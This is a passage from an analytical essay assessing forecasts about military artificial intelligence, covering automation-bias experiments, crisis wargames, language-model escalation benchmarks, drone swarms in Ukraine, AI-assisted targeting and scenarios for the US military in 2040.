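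But the experiment doesn't show that training made the difference. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the cadets took it in 2025. Cadets also got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. People who know they are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they tried.

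Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was not. The experimenters had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the label gave cadets no information about its accuracy, though Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of well-judged trust. In real life testing should make a system more reliable, but an officer who trusts the label can still end up relying on assumptions the testers missed.

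The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from a machine, which can be just as deadly. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system. The study reports nearly equal rates of aversion, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, but these look inflated. The cadets had about 520 easier rounds with AI advice, and the calculation uses 516 of them, so it seems to include rounds in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to correct.

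### From one person to a command staff

Neither experiment can establish how a command staff would behave. The main test of automation bias used only rounds in which participants could see the evidence. It shows how often people fail to question a machine when they are able to, but not what they do when they can't check its reasoning, which is the harder part of the ghost problem. No lives depended on the answers, and the cadets' reward was a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course points.

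A staff also divides the work. An analyst may pass on a system's warning, a planner may turn it into options, and a commander may choose between them. Suppose each of them misses 8 percent of the machine's errors. If all three check independently, they will all miss the same error about once in 2,000 errors. If the planner and the commander assume that the analyst has checked, the rate stays at 8 percent. Experiments on individuals can't show which is closer to real practice.

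Standing procedures matter too. In 2003 two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe an organisation that normally defaulted to automatic settings, where an error in an automated aid began a chain of human and machine failures. Operators who follow such a practice may be obeying orders rather than showing a personal bias. Kahn and colleagues accept that procedures could make people trust AI too much, and suggest experiments with teams to test this.

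### Crisis games and language models

For CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024), Jensen and two colleagues put 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, into a fictional crisis between two nuclear powers. Some players received an estimate of how far the rival had adopted AI, while the others knew only that it had some. The difference had no statistically significant effect on how players handled the early crisis or how they rated the risk of nuclear war. But after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, players who didn't know the extent of its AI responded more aggressively.

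CSIS infers that AI "does not pose risks on its own". A study of 29 people is too small to support that conclusion, since it could easily miss a real effect. The game also varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not whether an AI advised them, so it didn't test the ghost in the machine. The game does support a related worry in the 2020 article, that uncertainty about a rival's AI can make a conflict worse.

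The second line of research looks for assumptions in the language models themselves. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios, varying the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. Some models recommended force significantly more often than others, and the models tended to suggest more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, added the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory.

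The scenarios have no correct answers, so these differences do not prove error. They do show that an agency's choice of model can shift the advice it receives, much as the article predicted. Users can counteract this shift with instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, cut one small model's average escalation score in a simulated war game by 57 percent with a short instruction to consider de-escalation. The instruction adds another human assumption, but users can read and change it.

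In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report a different fault, inconsistency. They asked eight models each question five times, shuffling the order of the possible answers. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The models also chose nuclear options less often for the United States than for any other country, so the earlier finding about American aggressiveness does not extend to nuclear decisions. Staff who have time to ask more than once can catch inconsistency more easily than a hidden assumption, which would push the answers the same way each time.

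## Whether AI is a military revolution

A revolution in military affairs is a change in technology and organisation large enough to alter how wars are fought and who wins them. Slow adoption and bad advice don't rule one out, but Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo decline to say whether AI is one. Some scholars think AI will break with the past more sharply than even nuclear weapons did, because it brings a nonhuman intelligence into war. Others expect armed forces to use it mainly to improve somewhat on what they already do. Jensen and colleagues want to bring this debate "back down to earth" by asking how far armed forces will be able to adopt AI, and how much reason they will have to do so.

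Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo write that the world stands "at or near an inflection point", with unprecedented changes to military power coming soon. Yet they conclude that AI "does not yet promise to change states' abilities to prevail in major conflict". The two statements are compatible if the first is about how wars are fought and the second is about who wins them. On that reading, their answer to whether AI is a military revolution is roughly "not yet", but they never describe what would change it to "yes".

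### An enabler rather than a weapon

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) argues that the question is hard to answer partly because AI is an "enabling" technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, with uses in many other technologies. AI can steer a vehicle, interpret images or help to direct a campaign, and each use could change war a great deal or hardly at all.

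Horowitz also distinguishes a new technology from a military innovation, which is a significant change in how a force organises itself and fights. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but expected its planes to act as spotters for battleships. The innovation came when the American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield. Horowitz wrote that no use of AI yet met this standard.

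This is close to the view in "Algorithms at War", which takes its distinction between hardware and software from Horowitz's earlier work. But Horowitz also asks who would gain. If useful military programs resemble commercial ones, they will spread quickly and the first state to use them will have only a short lead. If they depend on secret military research, or on more computing power than most states can afford, the leaders will stay ahead for longer. Jensen and colleagues offer no equivalent analysis, so they give little idea of which states an AI revolution would favour.

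Cheap drones seem to be following the first path. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Nvidia's Jetson processors, which Russia buys through grey-market suppliers. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells AI guidance modules for $300 a drone. Neither side is likely to keep such an advantage for long.

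### Too slow and too fast

Jensen and colleagues predict that bureaucracy will slow the adoption of AI. They also warn that "rapid and uncoordinated adoption" makes it harder to educate the workforce and gives people less reason to question the technology. Their argument seems hard to disprove, since either slow or rapid adoption would appear to support it.

Different AI tools seem likely to spread at different speeds. Jensen and colleagues expect drone swarms to spread quickly because they fit existing procedures for precision strikes. They think armed forces are less likely to adopt AI rapidly for planning future wars or understanding an enemy's intentions. A force could then adopt AI slowly overall but recklessly in places. For example, one headquarters might quickly come to depend on a program that the rest of the force has never tested.

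This reading makes the article consistent, but it weakens the worry about the ghost in the machine, which is mainly a problem for warning and planning tools, the ones that should spread slowly. The worry still holds only because such a tool can be dangerous even if it is rare. For example, a single flawed warning system could start a war if it were in the wrong command post.

Horowitz's theory also gives a reason to doubt that swarms will spread quickly. He expects armed forces to find an innovation harder to adopt when it disrupts what they see as their main task or threatens the status of an elite such as fighter pilots. A swarm that made expensive aircraft look obsolete would do both. Jensen and colleagues themselves report that naval aviators resisted armed drones, much as Horowitz would predict.

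### Many drones, few swarms

Whether the forecast about swarms has come true depends on what counts as a swarm. In the strict sense, a swarm is a group of drones that communicate and coordinate their actions, so individually piloted drones don't qualify, no matter how many there are.

Russia and Ukraine make millions of uncrewed vehicles a year, most of them small aircraft flown by pilots through an onboard camera. The vast majority are far from autonomous, according to Steckler, who found that swarming was still immature in August 2026 and that at least one pilot remained in control. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated". A growing number of drones in Ukraine now trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. The cable keeps the pilot connected despite jamming, so these drones don't need autonomy to withstand it.

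AI does help in the last part of a drone's flight. If jamming cuts the link, terminal guidance keeps the drone on course for a target the pilot has already chosen. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate from March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A unit would then need to launch one or two drones, instead of five to ten, to get one to its target, though the strikes are still imprecise.

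Both sides of the debate can cite these figures. American weapons have had terminal guidance and automatic target recognition for decades, so the techniques are old. The scale and the price are new, and they have changed the fighting in Ukraine more than any single invention has. But that change comes mostly from cheap aircraft with human pilots, so it would be weak evidence for an *AI* revolution even if it decided the war.

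In *Robot wars* (2024), Anthony King argued that scholars overestimate what autonomous swarms can do, underestimate how much swarms depend on other weapons, and wrongly assume that swarms favour the attacker. The first criticism has held up well so far, partly because a small, expendable drone can't carry the sensors, batteries and computing power that autonomy needs. The best object-recognition models that run on such devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. Jensen and colleagues asked whether swarms would suit military procedures, but gave too little weight to whether the machines would be ready.

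### Language models in targeting

Software that advises people has meanwhile advanced faster than the article suggested it would. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System began by using AI to recognise objects in images. According to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, cited by Steckler, this raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, a language model from Anthropic, raised it to 5,000. Claude also reportedly played some part in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but its role is unclear.

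In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If this figure is comparable with those for Maven, the system can process targets far faster than American forces strike them, and something other than target processing limits the campaign. Steckler judges that the extra speed has brought no strategic success in Iran and has not fundamentally changed how America fights.

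The order in the forecast looks wrong, because by 2026 the United States was using a language model in wartime targeting while swarms were still immature. The reasoning behind the forecast was more accurate. Targeting software could spread quickly because it speeds up precision strikes that the US military already knew how to carry out, and Jensen and colleagues expected swarms to spread for the same reason. Choosing what to bomb tomorrow is also very different from planning a future war or working out what an enemy intends.

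Access to a planning tool is also different from integration across a force. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, but leaves guidance on how to do so for later. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, warns that adoption will stay confined to a few early-adopter offices unless the department builds up its policy, workforce and infrastructure. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano describe plans to put commercial models such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks, which would give a great many officers access. For the models to be integrated, staffs would have to plan with them routinely, have doctrine on when to rely on the results, and get the necessary data into the software. The forecast of slow integration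 has held so far, but there has been little time to test it.

There is less evidence about using AI to judge an enemy's intentions. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting, but thinks that leaders cannot rely on it for judgment and that it will not eliminate strategic surprise. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), which introduces a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, begins with the "prospect" of AI systems entering such decisions. These works give no indication that governments already use AI widely to judge their rivals' intentions, though governments would have good reason to keep such use secret.

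### An arms race over what?

Jensen and colleagues saw no threat transformative enough to produce an arms race "concentrated on discrete military capabilities", meaning a contest to build more or better versions of one particular thing. They based this view on earlier work about the spread of drones and accepted that this might change. But they feared an "arms-race mentality", in which leaders see a rival investing heavily in AI, overestimate how far its predictions are aimed at them, and spend more on their own AI.

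That mentality is now easy to find. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the chief technology officer of Palantir, the company behind Maven, believes the West has failed to deter China because of red tape. In the *Naval War College Review* (2026), Jonathan Compton analyses how rapidly AI and autonomous systems are multiplying in both countries.

A race over one AI capability is harder to identify, though cheap drones are the best candidate. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of expendable systems within 18 to 24 months. But its purpose was to offset China's advantage in mass, so it responded more to the size of China's forces than to their AI. Russia and Ukraine do adapt to each other's drones and jamming step by step, but enemies at war usually do this.

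The forecast has therefore held between the United States and China, but it is narrow. If AI is an enabling technology, states may compete over it as they did over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, a comparison Horowitz makes. Such competition could be intense and costly without ever centering on a single weapon.

### Judgment and the later literature

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) make a related argument from economics in *Prediction and Judgment*. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, a decision needs data about the situation, a prediction, a judgment about what to do given one's goals, and an action. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper. When something becomes cheaper, the things people need to use with it become more valuable, as cheap cars make roads more valuable. For AI those things are data and judgment, and both may be scarce in war. Goldfarb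 and Lindsay conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

Jensen and colleagues list human weaknesses that could spoil the benefits of AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay make the stronger claim that better AI could increase the need for human judgment. For example, if Maven helps staff process 5,000 targets a day but the air force can strike only 340, someone has to decide which 340 would help win the war. Their argument is weaker when a language model also recommends which targets to strike, because the model is then supplying something close to judgment, although people must still decide what the war is for.

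King cites "Algorithms at War" three times, once in a list with Goldfarb and Lindsay's article and twice for specific pages. One of the page references appears among works on race, gender and data, so it probably concerns biased data, which is a substantive use but on a side issue. Garcia (2024), *Algorithms and Decision-Making in Military Artificial Intelligence*, also cites the article. It argues that military algorithms reduce human beings to data and that international law does too little to restrain them. The citation is probably a passing mention, since Garcia's subject is not bureaucracy and the paper has nearly forty references in ten pages.

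Other analysts have reached a similar position through different arguments. Steckler builds on Horowitz and on Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who argues that states must spread a technology widely, not just invent it, to gain a military advantage. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, treats AI as a family of general-purpose technologies whose effect on the balance of power depends partly on organisation, culture and doctrine. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo were early to apply this view to AI, but they were not the only ones to hold it, so their influence is hard to measure.

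### Four scenarios for 2040

Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo developed the argument in *Information in War*, which Georgetown University Press published in October 2022. Most of the book is a history of early radar, North America's computerised air defence during the Cold War, the attempts of the US Army and Marine Corps to absorb new information technology, and the network that grew around the Predator drone.

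The book uses this history to derive two conditions for successful innovation. Institutions must let information and people move freely, and soldiers must be willing to revise their ideas about war. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four scenarios for the US military in 2040.

| Scenario | Institutions | Ideas about war | Historical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented Development | Closed | Open | US Army of the 1990s |
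| Wild Goose Chases | Open | Closed | French radar between the world wars |
| Stagnation | Closed | Closed | No single case |
| Promise Fulfilled | Open | Open | British radar before the Second World War |

Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo tell each scenario as a short story about the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, travelling to work. In the first excerpt, *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare* (2023), an Air Force colonel is in trouble over a swarm experiment that challenges the design of fighter squadrons. The model is General Gordon Sullivan, who tried to digitise the US Army in the 1990s. His ideas were good, but the change he wanted took another generation.

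*The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (2023) describes the opposite problem, in which there is money for AI and new units are created, but those units use new algorithms to fight old battles. When a program solves tactical problems faster than an old sergeant, the commander of the experiment complains that it can't see fighting spirit. France similarly paid for radar experiments but struggled to settle on one line of development or to fit radar into its ideas about fighting.

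*The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part III* (2023) is about stagnation, and is both the bleakest story and the funniest. A Marine holds a tortoise shell in front of his face and sneaks up on an automated sentry, which misclassifies him as an endangered species and signals all the other sentries to stand down. Real US Marines have fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part IV* (2023), the military succeeds, as Britain did when it built a radar network for air defence. The scientists, officers and politicians who built that network doubted that bombers alone could deter an attack.

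The series also provides the test that the 2020 article lacked. Change is real if armed forces create entirely new formations and ways of commanding them, and rewrite their basic doctrine. The United States in 2026 is a mixed case by that test. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be a new organisation, but the most important wartime use of AI has been to speed up a familiar kind of air campaign. This looks most like the Wild Goose Chases scenario, which Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo thought less likely than Fragmented Development.

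The comparison with radar is limited because radar had one main job, while AI has many. A single force could therefore be in several of these scenarios at once. For example, it might fulfil the promise of AI in logistics but stagnate in planning.

*Foreign Affairs* described the book as less about AI's military promise than about "why that promise may not be realized". In a more critical review for Air University Press, Heather Venable liked the emphasis on contrarians but found the evidence uneven, with 43 pages on radar and about 12 on the computerised air-defence system. The book attributes that system's success to the openness of a newly independent Air Force, but Venable saw no compelling evidence that a new service was an open one. She also found the conclusion hard to dispute, because hardly anyone would argue that innovation goes best when small, isolated groups cannot experiment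 or challenge received ideas. The scenarios share this weakness, because "open" institutions are much harder to identify before an innovation has worked than afterwards.

### From restraint to "widespread embrace"

The advice changed more than the diagnosis. In 2020 Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo wanted to restrain irresponsible uses of AI. In August 2023 they called for "a widespread embrace of AI/ML [machine learning] capabilities" and for bottom-up experiments, with Ukraine's Delta as a model. By November Cuomo and colleagues wanted the US military to have a clear edge over China by 2040. They praised Replicator and attacked the "court eunuchs and mandarins" who would slow it down.

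"Algorithms at War" and Part II of the series use the image of ghosts differently. In the 2020 article, the ghosts are assumptions inside an AI system that could mislead its users. In Part II, they are old ideas about war that disrupt modernisation "like ghosts in the machine". The 2020 article hinted at this when it warned of old assumptions haunting new software, but by Part II the main danger had changed from trusting AI too much to failing to use it.

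Events may explain part of the shift. By 2023 chatbots had arrived, Ukraine was using AI in a major war, and Cuomo was advising the Pentagon's policy office. The three also kept some of their caution. They asked for wargames and "red teams" that look for flaws in a plan, and wrote that if nine out of ten officers agree about a new concept, the tenth has a duty to question it. But their 2023 argument makes a second round of approval for a weapon look more like obstruction than the safeguard it appears to be in the 2020 one.

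The book's historical cases can't show which emphasis is right, because they compare forces that managed to adopt a technology with forces that didn't. They provide little evidence about what happens to a force that relies on a new system too soon.
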